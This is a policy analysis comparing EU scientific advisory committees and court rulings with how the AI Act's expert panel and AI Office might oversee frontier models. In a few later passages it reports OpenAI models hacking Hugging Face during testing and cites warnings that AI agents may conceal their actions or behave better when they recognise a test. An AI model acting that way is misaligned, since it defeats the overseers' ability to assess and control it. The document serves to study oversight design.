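Gehring and Krapohl compare the political oversight to a fire alarm. The Commission and the governments do not inspect every opinion, but they can step in if a company or an outvoted committee member alerts them. The lecanemab case fits this description, because the CHMP had adopted its opinion by majority vote and governments then failed to agree. But nothing published shows that the outvoted members alerted the Commission or the governments.

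The best test of whether a committee tailors its advice to what it thinks the Commission wants is how it responds when the Commission openly expresses doubt. When the Commission returned the Translarna opinion, the CHMP could see that the Commission would welcome a softer answer, but it still advised against renewal. Two such cases can't establish how the committee behaves in general, but they are better evidence of its independence than hundreds of decisions on which everyone agreed from the start.

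### Measuring the AI panel's influence

The AI panel will never have a record like 262 out of 262, because developers do not apply to it for approval. Its advice constrains the AI Office only if it changes what the Office does. To judge that, outsiders need to know what the Office intended to do before it received the advice.

Suppose the AI Office says it sees no reason to put a model in the systemic-risk class, but the Commission adds the model after the panel sends a qualified alert arguing that it belongs there. That one case would be better evidence of the panel's influence than ten alerts about models already under investigation. By the same standard, the questions the panel contributed for OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence of influence.

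The percentage of alerts that the AI Office acts on will mean little for years. Alerts need a majority of the panel, so there may be very few. Even if the Office decided at random, with a 50% chance of acting on each alert, it would act on all of the first three one time in eight.

Dates will be more useful, because a late response may have the same effect as a refusal. A model can stay on sale while officials consider an alert, much as a chemical stays in use while the Commission drafts a decision. The two-week limit for deciding whether to act on an alert does not cover how long the action itself takes. A good record would give the dates on which the panel adopted the alert, the AI Office accepted it as complete, and the company had to change something.

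Advice on testing needs to be compared in more detail with the test that is adopted. The panel might recommend giving a model 100 attempts to break into a test network, and the AI Office might adopt the test but allow only ten. If the model succeeds in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts would reveal the danger 87% of the time and ten only 18% of the time. The Commission could still truthfully say it had adopted the panel's test, and readers would notice the change only if they could compare the recommendation with the final version.

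The panel could also achieve a perfect record by sending only alerts it knew the AI Office would welcome. Seeing which alerts members proposed but did not adopt would help outsiders detect this, particularly if the members explained why they held back. Cases in which the AI Office asked the panel to reconsider and the panel repeated its advice, as the CHMP did with Translarna, would also help.

A committee's influence depends as much on which questions it receives as on whether its answers are followed. Gehring and Krapohl contrast EMA, which receives every application first, with older scientific committees that the Commission could consult more or less as it wished. The AI panel is closer to those older committees, although it can start work on its own initiative. If the AI Office sent the panel only routine questions and took the hardest ones to outside contractors, it could follow all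 the panel's recommendations and still decide the important matters without the panel's advice.

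## What do the courts say when the Commission follows or rejects an opinion?

The EU's courts let the Commission reject a scientific opinion only if it gives reasons of at least the same scientific quality. They can also annul a decision that follows an opinion if the committee overlooked something important.

Most of these cases start in the General Court, which was called the Court of First Instance until 2009. The losing side may appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The judges check whether officials considered all the relevant evidence, explained their decision and avoided a "manifest error", which roughly means a conclusion that the evidence can't support. Neither court is supposed to decide which scientist is right.

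### An antibiotic in pig feed

Farmers used to mix the antibiotic virginiamycin into feed to make animals grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that doctors also use to treat some human infections. In January 1998 Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed, fearing that bacteria in animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so the ban addressed a future risk.

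The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), one of the bodies that advised it before EFSA existed. SCAN concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Days later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of such a transfer, but SCAN replied that it added nothing new.

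In December the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed throughout the EU as a precaution. Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, sued.

In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), Pfizer accepted that SCAN's opinion was not binding, but two industry associations supporting the company argued that it was. The Council told the court that nothing SCAN wrote could influence its position. The Court of First Instance rejected both the associations' argument and the Council's, and upheld the ban.

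The courts require officials to put factual questions to the committee and then check whether its reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. If officials reject its conclusion, they must give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with the opinion. They can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of at least equal weight. They can also accept part of the committee's analysis and use it to support a different decision. The Commission's internal guidelines on chemicals still follow this test closely.

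The Council passed the test mainly by using SCAN's own analysis, along with reports from international and national bodies. SCAN had considered whether Danes were in immediate danger, while the Council considered whether the whole EU might later lose a useful medicine, since resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it spreads. Whether to wait for better data is a question of risk management, and people who agree on all of SCAN's facts could still answer it differently. SCAN had arguably gone beyond its scientific role and into that question when it wrote that the data did not justify a ban.

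The judges also explained why expert advice should not bind politicians. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, whereas SCAN's members had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority," they wrote. The Commission had made a similar argument in 2000 for keeping EFSA out of risk management.

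Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, agreed that scientists should not decide whether an uncertain risk is acceptable to society. He thought the duty to give scientific reasons would stop politicians from citing precaution whenever it suited them. The ruling partly supports this, since it bars measures based on a "purely hypothetical" risk.

The Court was more lenient about the rat study. It held that SCAN's brief dismissal of the study was not a proper opinion, because SCAN had given no reasons and had not followed its own rules of procedure. The institutions should normally have obtained a proper opinion, but the Court excused them because they already knew enough to take the study into account. In *Alpharma*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics although the Commission had not consulted SCAN about the drug's risks. The standard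 is demanding in principle, but the Court applied it leniently to measures meant to protect health.

### A medicine the Commission refused

The Commission had less success when it refused to authorise Orphacol, the liver drug that EMA's committee for human medicines (CHMP) had twice recommended. Orphacol contains cholic acid and treats two inherited disorders that can kill babies who are not treated in their first weeks or months. The French company Laboratoires CTRS applied for authorisation in October 2009.

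CTRS had no clinical trials of its own. EU law lets a company rely on published studies instead if doctors in the EU have used the active substance for at least ten years with recognised efficacy and acceptable safety. French hospitals had given patients individually prepared cholic acid from 1993 to 2007. The CHMP accepted this evidence and issued favourable opinions in December 2010 and April 2011.

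The Commission nevertheless drafted a refusal. The committee of member states rejected the draft in October 2011, and so did the appeal committee in November. According to Agence Europe's *Orphacol, Court of Justice to rule in 2013* (2013), all 27 member states had supported the drug. CTRS sued in January 2012.

According to the company's lawyers, quoted in PharmaTimes' *EU Court throws out Commission “no” to orphan drug* (2013), the Commission then replaced its refusal with a reworded one "on the eve of the hearing". The judges saw no need to rule on a refusal that no longer existed, so CTRS had to bring a second case in July 2012. The General Court gave it priority and annulled the new refusal a year later.

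CTRS won on all three substantive grounds. The Commission had argued that hospital preparations could not prove well-established use, but the Court found the French practice systematic and well documented. The Commission had also argued that a company relying on well-established use could not claim exceptional circumstances to excuse gaps in its data. The Court disagreed. *The General Court annuls the Commission's decision* (General Court of the European Union, 2013) explains why the gaps were excusable: doctors had diagnosed only 90 patients when CTRS applied, and the CHMP considered a controlled trial unethical because it would expose patients to serious liver damage or death. The Commission had not disputed that assessment. The Court also rejected the Commission's claim that approval would undermine the rules on children's medicines and the protection of innovation.

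The Commission authorised Orphacol on 12 September 2013, ten weeks after the judgment and 33 months after the CHMP's first favourable opinion.

*Orphacol* is weaker evidence that scientific advice has legal force than it first appears. The Commission lost mainly because it had misread medicines law, not because its science was worse than the committee's. The CHMP's opinion still helped CTRS, because the Commission could hardly demand a trial when it had not challenged the finding that one would be unethical.

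The judgment also left open a question about comitology. The Commission may not adopt a draft that a qualified majority of member states opposes in the appeal committee, yet it refused Orphacol six months after that committee had rejected its draft. CTRS complained about this, but according to Brick Court Chambers, the Court had already annulled the refusal on other grounds and did not rule on the complaint. Separately, Gilles Pargneaux, a French member of the European Parliament, said he had documents showing that the Commission had dealt directly with an American company developing a rival drug. A Commission spokesperson dismissed a newspaper article that made similar claims as "peppered with errors".

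### Titanium dioxide and the weight of dust

The Commission can follow a committee's advice and still lose in court. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, toys and medicines. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. RAC, ECHA's risk committee, preferred the milder label of suspected carcinogen and adopted its opinion by consensus in September 2017. The Commission followed RAC in an October 2019 regulation covering powders that contain at least 1% of very small particles.

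Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued the Commission. Five governments, ECHA, the European Parliament and the Council supported the Commission, according to the EU General Court's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

The case depended largely on one study, in which rats breathed in the powder and developed lung tumours. Lungs can clear only a limited amount of dust, and if researchers overload them too heavily, the resulting tumours are weak evidence about the substance itself. RAC calculated how much space the dust took up in the rats' lungs using the density of single, solid particles of titanium dioxide. But tiny particles clump together, and the clumps contain gaps.

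Suppose that solid titanium dioxide weighs 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre and that the clumps are half empty. Two milligrams of dust would fill half a cubic millimetre by RAC's method but a whole one in reality. A study could therefore seem reliable even though the rats' lungs contained twice the acceptable volume of dust.

The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 because it found a manifest error in how the Commission had judged the study's reliability. It added that the law covers only substances with an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, whereas the harm here came from particles building up in the lungs. France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the annulment.

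On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice accepted part of the appeal's reasoning but upheld the annulment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). It held that the lower court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether RAC had used an appropriate density, because that was a scientific question. But it found that RAC had failed to consider whether clumping affected its calculation, and so had not taken all the relevant factors into account. The Court of Justice did not examine the argument about intrinsic properties.

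Under this approach, judges may fault a committee for overlooking clumping but may not choose the right density themselves. Bailleux, in a commentary on the case, thinks the Court relied on such distinctions because it was reluctant to review the science openly. The distinction is thin, since judges need to know some science to call clumping relevant. It is still useful in practice, because a committee that examined clumping and explained why it made no difference could reach the same conclusion again, and the courts would have less reason to intervene.

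### Authorising chemicals on incomplete evidence

The Commission lost two cases about REACH, the EU's chemicals law, because it had authorised dangerous substances without resolving gaps in the evidence. If a company can't adequately control the risk from such a substance, the Commission may authorise a use only if its benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

One case concerned two lead chromate pigments, which colour paint on bridges, cranes and roads bright yellow or red. They can cause cancer and harm human reproduction. The company DCC Maastricht applied to sell them for six uses, and RAC and SEAC (ECHA's economic committee) gave opinions on each use. When the member states discussed the draft decision, two of them and Norway reported that they did not use the pigments in yellow road markings, and one of them had banned this use 20 years earlier. Even so, 23 states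 voted for the authorisation and three voted against.

The Commission granted the authorisation in September 2016, but only for uses where no other substance could perform well enough. It also required the companies buying the pigments to report by mid-2017 on possible alternatives and to prove that they needed lead chromates, so in effect it would collect much of the proof after allowing the sales.

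Sweden, which had voted against the draft, sued and won in 2019. On appeal, the Commission admitted that alternatives were on the market but argued that none performed as well. It had treated any alternative that performed less well as unsuitable. It also complained that the General Court had demanded impossible certainty.

In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that complaint, saying that neither the applicant nor the Commission has to prove with absolute certainty that no alternatives exist. But the Commission must verify that the legal conditions are met, and the Court upheld the finding that it had not done so, according to VATupdate's *ECJ has dismissed the Commission's appeal in the lead chromate pigments case* (2021). If real uncertainty about alternatives remains after that check, the applicant has not proved its case and can't receive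 an authorisation.

The European Parliament brought the other case, over chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. In April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled much of an authorisation the Commission had granted in late 2020. The Commission had weighed the benefits against an inadequate risk assessment and had too little information about alternatives, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a Danish summary of the judgment. RAC itself had found significant uncertainties, as Compliance & Risks' *Serious Concerns Voiced Regarding the Decision to Withdraw Hexavalent Chrome REACH Authorizations* (2023) reports, and these became evidence against the Commission.

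The Court kept the annulled authorisation in force for up to a year because the use of chromium trioxide would otherwise have gone unregulated.

### How advice acquires legal force

These rulings give committees some power over the Commission, although their opinions don't bind it. If the Commission disagrees with an opinion, it must match the opinion's level of scientific argument. Companies, governments and the Parliament can also use the detailed opinion against the Commission in court.

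Courts do not normally hear a case against an opinion on its own, but they can examine the opinion when someone challenges a decision based on it. One such case arose after the Commission withdrew several appetite suppressants from the market in 2000. The medicines committee had changed its view of the drugs in 1999 using exactly the same data as in 1996. The Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*). The Commission can't take away a company's authorisation just because experts have changed their minds, if neither the evidence nor the standard for acceptable risk has changed.

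The courts also limit how often the Commission can send back an opinion, as it did with the CHMP's advice on Translarna. In *Pharos*, a 1999 case about a veterinary drug, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to seek a further opinion when a file was complex and politically sensitive. But in a 2013 case about genetically modified crops, the General Court ruled that the Commission could not keep asking EFSA for opinions "in a dilatory manner" while it waited for new data. In *Orphacol*, García Molyneux (2013) contrasts that warning with the Orphacol judgment, in which the court did not decide the comitology complaint.

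Companies and governments tend to sue over the decisions they think are weakest, so these defeats are poor evidence of how often the Commission or its committees make mistakes. The courts also uphold contested assessments. In July 2025, for example, the General Court rejected a challenge by several companies to ECHA's decision to list melamine, an industrial chemical, as a substance of very high concern, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms ECHA’s decision identifying melamine*.

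### Could anyone sue over the AI panel's advice?

No EU court has yet ruled on advice from the AI panel. How judges would treat it has to be inferred from the AI Act, from the regulation that created the panel, and from these older judgments, none of which concerned AI.

A developer could most easily go to court if the Commission fined it or placed its model in the systemic-risk class. It could challenge that decision and, through it, any panel opinion the Commission had relied on. Suppose the panel reports that a model can break into company networks but does not consider that the test network had no security staff. Following the titanium dioxide judgment, a court could annul the decision without ruling on how dangerous the model was. If the panel had discussed the missing staff and explained why the result was still alarming, the court would probably let the panel's conclusion stand.

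If the Commission instead decided against a panel opinion, *Pfizer* suggests that it would have to answer the opinion at the same scientific level. Officials could easily answer two pages of general concern, but a report with methods, test results and margins of error would take comparable work to rebut. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, though the Office could also use evidence from the outside specialists it has hired.

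It would be much harder to challenge the closing of an alert, because the courts annul only acts with legal effects. In *Laboratoires CTRS v European Commission* (2015), a later dispute over a rival drug, the General Court of the European Union confirmed that the reasoning in a decision cannot be challenged separately from what the decision orders. When the AI Office closes an alert, it orders nothing and leaves the developer's duties unchanged, so the Commission could argue that there is nothing to annul.

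| Who might sue over a closed alert? | Closest precedent | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | CTRS challenged the refusal of its own drug | The closure benefits the developer |
| A member state or the European Parliament | Sweden sued over lead chromates, Parliament over chromium trioxide | The closure may have no legal effects |
| A member of the panel | In 2003 a court refused to hear a scientist's challenge to the approval of a drug she had studied | Expertise alone does not give someone the right to sue |
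| A campaign group | Four groups sued after the Commission refused to review the lead chromates authorisation | That review procedure is for environmental law, which may not cover AI |

The scientist was Nancy Olivieri, whose case appears in Times Higher Education's *Scientist who has studied and published in the field lacks standing* (2003). Her defeat suggests that panel members who voted for an alert could not sue merely because they knew the evidence well. The panel itself has an even weaker position, because it is an advisory group inside the Commission and its regulation gives it no right to go to court.

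A government or the Parliament might instead sue the Commission for failing to act. This would be difficult too, because the AI Act allows the AI Office to respond to an alert but does not require it to take any particular measure. CTRS brought such a claim in its first Orphacol case, and the General Court held it inadmissible.

The European Ombudsman is a more realistic option for most people. Any EU citizen or resident can complain, even if the closure has no legal effects. The Ombudsman can inspect files, as in the inquiry into late chemicals decisions, but can't overturn a decision.

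Even if a court accepted a case, it might have little to review. In *Pfizer* the judges could compare SCAN's published opinion with the reasons the Council gave in the text of the ban, but the AI Office might close an unpublished alert without giving reasons, after only three panel members had read the company's documents. The EU treaties require reasons for legal acts, but that duty would help only if closing an alert counted as a legal act. A court can order the Commission to produce confidential files, but someone outside the Commission would first have to learn that the alert existed. Governments are the most likely to find out, through their seats on the AI Board.

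The courts are also slow compared with AI development. CTRS waited a year for its second judgment even with priority treatment, Sweden's case took more than four years including the appeal, and the titanium dioxide dispute took about five. A developer would probably have replaced the model long before a final ruling, so the ruling would mainly affect how the AI Office handled later alerts.

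## Where does the comparison with frontier AI hold, and where does it fail?

The older committees are a good guide to how the AI panel will get evidence and recruit experts. Both depend on companies for data and compete with industry for experts, and the Commission makes the decisions in both cases. The older committees are less useful for working out how to assess a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers need no approval to release one, scientists have not agreed how to test it, and it could be out of date before a review as long as EFSA's was finished.

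| Feature | Medicines and pesticides | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Needed | Not needed |
| Who must prove safety | The company that applies | The developer judges its own model; the AI Office needs grounds to intervene |
| Test methods | Mostly agreed between countries | Still under development |
| Length of assessment | About a year for a drug, about three for glyphosate's last renewal | No standard assessment |
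| Number of companies | Many | Few |
| Changes after release | The substance stays the same | Developers and users both change the model |

### Approval and proof

The AI panel lacks the leverage that the CHMP gets from approval before sale. Under the AI Act, a developer that is satisfied with its own assessment can release its model, and the AI Office has to make a case against it afterwards. Officials sometimes talk as if the EU had the same leverage over AI. On 14 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said companies had to prove that their AI services were safe for citizens, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*.

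The burden of proof matters most when the evidence on safety is inconclusive. Suppose a developer has a model try 20 times to break into a test network, and every attempt fails. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, but it would fail 50 times in a row only about 0.5% of the time. If the developer needed approval, an assessor could insist on 50 attempts and keep the model off the market until they were done. If the developer doesn't need approval, it can release the model after 20 attempts, and the AI Office has to demand the other 30 or run them itself.

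Many European specialists wanted something stricter than self-assessment even before the Act's rules took effect. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 experts on AI policy in mid-2024. Of those who answered a question about continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice, 80% were opposed. Some suggested high standards like those of the US Food and Drug Administration. The survey invited 203 people, and hardly any of those who replied worked in industry, so AI companies' staff might have answered differently.

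Governments have since moved towards testing before release. In May 2026 the US administration announced that it intended to test frontier models before public release (Data & Society, *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, 2026). On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory testing and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Spain, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

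A duty to test is weaker than a duty to obtain approval, because unless someone has the power to refuse release, a developer could run the test, report a worrying result and release the model anyway.

Even full approval before sale would not cover harm done during testing, a gap that matters little for food or medicines. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while the company was testing them, so approval before sale would not have prevented the incident. A new pesticide in a locked laboratory can't harm people in another country, but a model under test can if it reaches the internet. Rules for preventing laboratory accidents are a closer comparison here than rules for authorising products.

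### Tests that everyone accepts

Pesticide companies carry out most safety studies under OECD guidelines, which specify, for example, how many animals a study needs and how long they should receive the chemical. A separate set of rules, good laboratory practice, covers how laboratories plan studies and keep records, so that inspectors can check the work later. An assessor at the European Food Safety Authority can therefore compare studies from several countries without first working out how each laboratory operates.

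AI had no comparable standards for testing general-purpose models when Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. They pointed out that rewording questions could substantially change a model's score. They wanted results that were accurate within the test, informative to regulators about the real world, and reproducible. They also wanted other organisations to be able to run the tests on their own equipment.

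Their example of a failure to reflect the real world was Meta's testing of its model Llama 3. Meta tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but not what it would do after someone removed its safeguards, which could be done cheaply with further training. A toxicologist would recognise the same problem in a pesticide test that included only people wearing gloves.

Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce of independent researchers, possibly within the scientific panel, to write standards and keep revising them. They thought rigid standards could do harm, partly because test questions leak into the data that developers use to train models. Toxicology has no equivalent problem, because publishing a test guideline does not change how rats respond to a chemical.

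The AI Office has first considered who should run the tests. In July 2026 it met experts from 19 organisations to discuss a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the Office's views as subject to change. A scoring system could prevent a developer from hiring a friendly or incompetent tester, but two qualified, independent testers could still use different methods and reach different results.

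Agreed methods would not end disputes, as the argument over glyphosate studies in mice showed. But that argument was narrow enough for other scientists to follow, because they knew how the laboratories had treated the mice. Experts on AI risk often can't narrow their disputes to that degree.

A deeper difference is that an AI model may respond to the safeguards around it. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, published a brief on the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that current training can lead AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. It leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

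A chemical causes the same damage whether or not it is being tested. If an AI agent can recognise a test and behave better during it, repeating the test a thousand times would only measure that better behaviour more precisely. The kind of statistics that reassure a drug regulator would then make the agent look safer than it is.

The UN panel nevertheless thinks AI can learn from older fields. Qinghua Lu, one of its members, said aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Lu added that these practices might not be enough for more capable and autonomous agents, and wanted assurance that covered both the AI and the system around it. Of the three practices, incident reporting seems the easiest to transfer, because it doesn't require scientists to agree on a test first.

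### Three years in a fast market

The companies that sell glyphosate applied for its latest renewal in 2020, and the Commission decided in November 2023. Suppose an AI developer submitted a model for review on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and releases a stronger model every three months. The table shows when reviews of various lengths would end and how many newer models would be on the market by then.

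| Procedure | Time | End date | Newer models on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide review as long as glyphosate's | About 3 years | August 2029 | 12 |
| New drug, from application to decision | About 14 months | October 2027 | 4 |
| "Very complex" opinion from the Commission's non-food committees | More than 9 months | After May 2027 | 3 or more |
| AI Office's decision on whether to act on a complete alert | 2 weeks | August 2026 | 0 |

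Glyphosate did not change during its review, and farmers could use the conclusion for another ten years. An equally careful opinion on the AI model would have little practical use by August 2029. The dangers can also change during a review. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, said that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities in 2026. A committee that had fixed its questions that January might have left out the most important one, about cyberattacks.

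The UN panel considers this a general problem for governments. In its July report, the panel found that today's governance systems were not designed for technology that evolves so quickly, according to UN News (2026). It also described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers who need reliable scientific data. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed European experts, and 81% thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years.

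The table makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because reviewers would not have to start again with each model. A developer's successive models may share training methods, security arrangements and procedures for deciding when to release. An assessment of those would go out of date more slowly than a test score. But reviewers would still have to check each new model for capabilities its predecessors lacked.

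### Products that keep changing

Models also change after release, as developers update them and customers train them further or connect them to other software. A regulator that required a new assessment after every change would never finish, but without any reassessment its approval could end up applying to a version that nobody uses.

Novelli and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from medicine. A company would submit a plan describing the changes it expected to make and how it would check each one. If the regulator approved the plan, the company could make those changes without another full assessment. The proposal is for "high-risk" AI systems, which the AI Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that such plans could not cover spontaneous changes by developers or users.

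The Commission has proposed letting medical device manufacturers agree changes in advance with the organisations that certify their products, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. This approach suits a scanner whose software will learn to recognise one more kind of tumour. It would help less with a frontier model, because developers often discover what a new version can do only after training it.

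An AI model and the products other companies build from it are better compared to a pesticide's active substance and the products that contain it. A software company may take a general-purpose model, give it access to email and a bank account, and sell the result as an office assistant. The AI panel mainly studies the model, just as EFSA studied pure glyphosate while many people wanted to know about Roundup, a weedkiller that contains it.

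An AI model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can run programs. The UN panel similarly found that the challenge for governments was shifting from models to agents.

### Depending on the developer

The AI Office, like EFSA, depends on companies' data, but the gap between what companies know about their products and what outsiders know is wider for AI than for pesticides. A university can buy glyphosate and test it on rats, but it needs the developer's permission to inspect the inside of a closed AI model or to test an unreleased one.

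The open letter, sent in November 2026, addressed this problem. It was written by three non-profit organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to gain the ability to verify such claims, for example about test results or how much computing power went into a model. They also urged the Commission to use the Act's stronger measures if requests for information were not enough, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market.

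Verification matters because even an excellent expert can't tell from a developer's declaration whether it left out some of the computing power used in training. For example, a developer might report 9 × 10²⁴ training operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵ for the systemic-risk class, but omit a later round of training that took another 2 × 10²⁴. The true total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

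The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisers made a related argument on 16 November. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they recommended that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. They also recommended letting low-risk uses advance faster and requiring stronger testing for systems that are highly autonomous or difficult to withdraw. Campaigners have also made the case for independent evaluation to the Commission.

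There are far fewer frontier developers than drug or chemical companies. Sixteen companies signed international safety commitments on AI in 2024, and not all of them build the most capable models. Having so few developers makes some of the AI Office's work easier, since a small team can get to know each one, but it also makes independent experts harder to find. A toxicologist who once advised a sweetener company can still assess the products of many others, whereas an AI engineer who has worked for two leading developers may have ties to a large part of the industry. Novelli and colleagues write that the AI Office must also compete for staff with some of the best-funded companies in the world.

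### Medical devices

The EU's expert panels on medical devices are a closer precedent for AI oversight than EFSA or the CHMP. They advise on products that engineers keep modifying, and they closely review only a small share of those products. *EU's Medical Device Expert Panels* attributes the stricter 2017 rules that introduced these reviews partly to scandals over failed metal hip implants and breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

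A medical device manufacturer in the EU goes to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify products. No EU committee approves the device. For certain high-risk devices, including some implants, the notified body must send its assessment of the clinical evidence to the expert panels before it can issue a certificate. Screening experts first decide whether the device needs a full opinion, based on how new it is, whether it raises serious health concerns and whether reports of serious incidents have increased.

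The figures below combine the European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2024* and the European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025*.

| Year | Applications screened | Full opinions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 3 |
| 2022 | 29 | 7 |
| 2023 | 48 | 1 |
| 2024 | 73 | 6 |
| 2025 | 118 | 14 |

Over the five years, the panels screened 277 applications and completed 31 opinions, about one for every nine applications. *Commentary on the European Medicines Agency's extended mandate* reports that more than 500,000 medical devices are on the EU market, so the panels see only a tiny fraction of them. Screening lets a small number of specialists concentrate on unfamiliar products. An AI body could use screening the same way, spending little time on a routine update and much more on a model with a new ability.

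The panels' opinions don't bind the notified body, but a notified body that departs from one must justify its decision publicly. This duty seems to affect behaviour before any disagreement. At a workshop in December 2025, notified bodies said that when they were uncertain they often asked manufacturers for stronger evidence, to reduce the risk of conflict with a panel. The European Medicines Agency's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) also records a complaint that some opinions raised broad concerns and the notified body had no way to ask what would resolve them.

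The panels have the opposite problem, because nobody tells them what happens to their advice. Most of the first ten opinions recommended more clinical data and a review of the product's risks, according to Citeline's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published*. The panel members may never learn whether the manufacturer supplied the data, so they can't easily tell which of their concerns were justified, and outsiders can't calculate how often notified bodies follow the panels' advice.

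Publication is slow because EMA waits until the notified body has finished its work. The European Medicines Agency (2026) listed 17 opinions still awaiting publication on 15 July 2026. The oldest was 20 months old, and eight had been waiting for more than a year. Eleven dated from 2025, so EMA could have published at most three of that year's 14 opinions. Secrecy until certification protects a manufacturer whose product is not yet on sale. But if a developer replaces its AI model every few months, the same rule would often delay publication of the advice until after the model had been replaced.

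The panels also give manufacturers advice early in development, when it is cheaper to change a trial. They finished 17 cases in a pilot in 2024 but only nine in 2025, after EMA had opened the service for regular use. In a presentation for EMA, da Rocha Dias and Antunes (2025) suggested that uncertainty about future changes to the law had put manufacturers off. EMA keeps the advice letters confidential, so other companies can't learn from them.

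The Commission's proposal to simplify the device rules would broaden the composition and role of the expert panels, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission proposes reform of the Medical Devices Regulation*. It would also reduce notified bodies' involvement with lower-risk products. If lawmakers accept the proposal, expert review will concentrate more on the riskiest devices.

Notified bodies can ask for more evidence because the manufacturer needs their certificate. The comparison with AI is limited because an evaluator hired by an AI developer has no certificate to withhold. Novelli and colleagues also report concerns that notified bodies lose neutrality because the companies they assess pay them. AI evaluators who depend on a few large developers for work could face the same pressure, and the AI Office's scoring system would have to detect it.

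### The Commission's own committees

The Commission's two committees on non-food risks are the closest to the AI panel in legal position, since they too belong to no agency. The one on consumer products gets its influence mainly from cosmetics law. Manufacturers may use a preservative, colouring or sunscreen filter only if it is on an EU list, and the Commission consults the committee before changing the list. The committee is therefore regularly involved in decisions about products, even though it sits inside the Commission's own system. The AI Office can choose whether to consult its panel about a particular model, so the panel could have much less influence than the consumer committee despite having the same legal status.

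These committees are faster than a pesticide review, since only their "very complex" opinions seem to take more than nine months, but they may still be too slow for individual AI models. Their timetable would suit general advice, such as how to test whether models can help people make biological weapons, but not a warning about a model that is already attacking a company's computers.

### An agency or the Commission?

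Before the AI Act, the European Parliament called in 2017 and again in 2019 for an EU agency for AI to provide technical, legal and ethical expertise. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) considered an agency that might coordinate other bodies, analyse AI, develop policies or tools, or investigate. Stix did not argue for a particular version, but thought a European agency was realistic within ten years.

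Stix mainly warned that early choices last, because institutions are hard to change once they exist. The EU then gave most of the work on general-purpose models to the AI Office, inside the Commission. If she is right, moving that work to an agency will be harder in 2030 than it would have been in 2021, when there were no staff, procedures or departmental interests involved.

Novelli and colleagues analysed how the Commission's choice affected the Office's autonomy. The Office has no legal personality, and the management plan of the Commission's digital department guides its priorities and resources. It prepares binding decisions for the Commission but can't adopt them. Under its founding decision, it must both enforce the AI Act and support the rapid development of trustworthy AI that makes the EU more competitive. Britain's agriculture ministry had a similar mix of duties during the BSE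 crisis, though the AI Office at least has a law to enforce.

In their view, an agency like EFSA or EMA would have a defined mission and more freedom from the Commission's political agenda. It might also take binding decisions, subject to appeal. That would give it more power than EFSA and the CHMP, which only advise the Commission on the products they assess. *Meroni* would limit how much discretion lawmakers could delegate to it.

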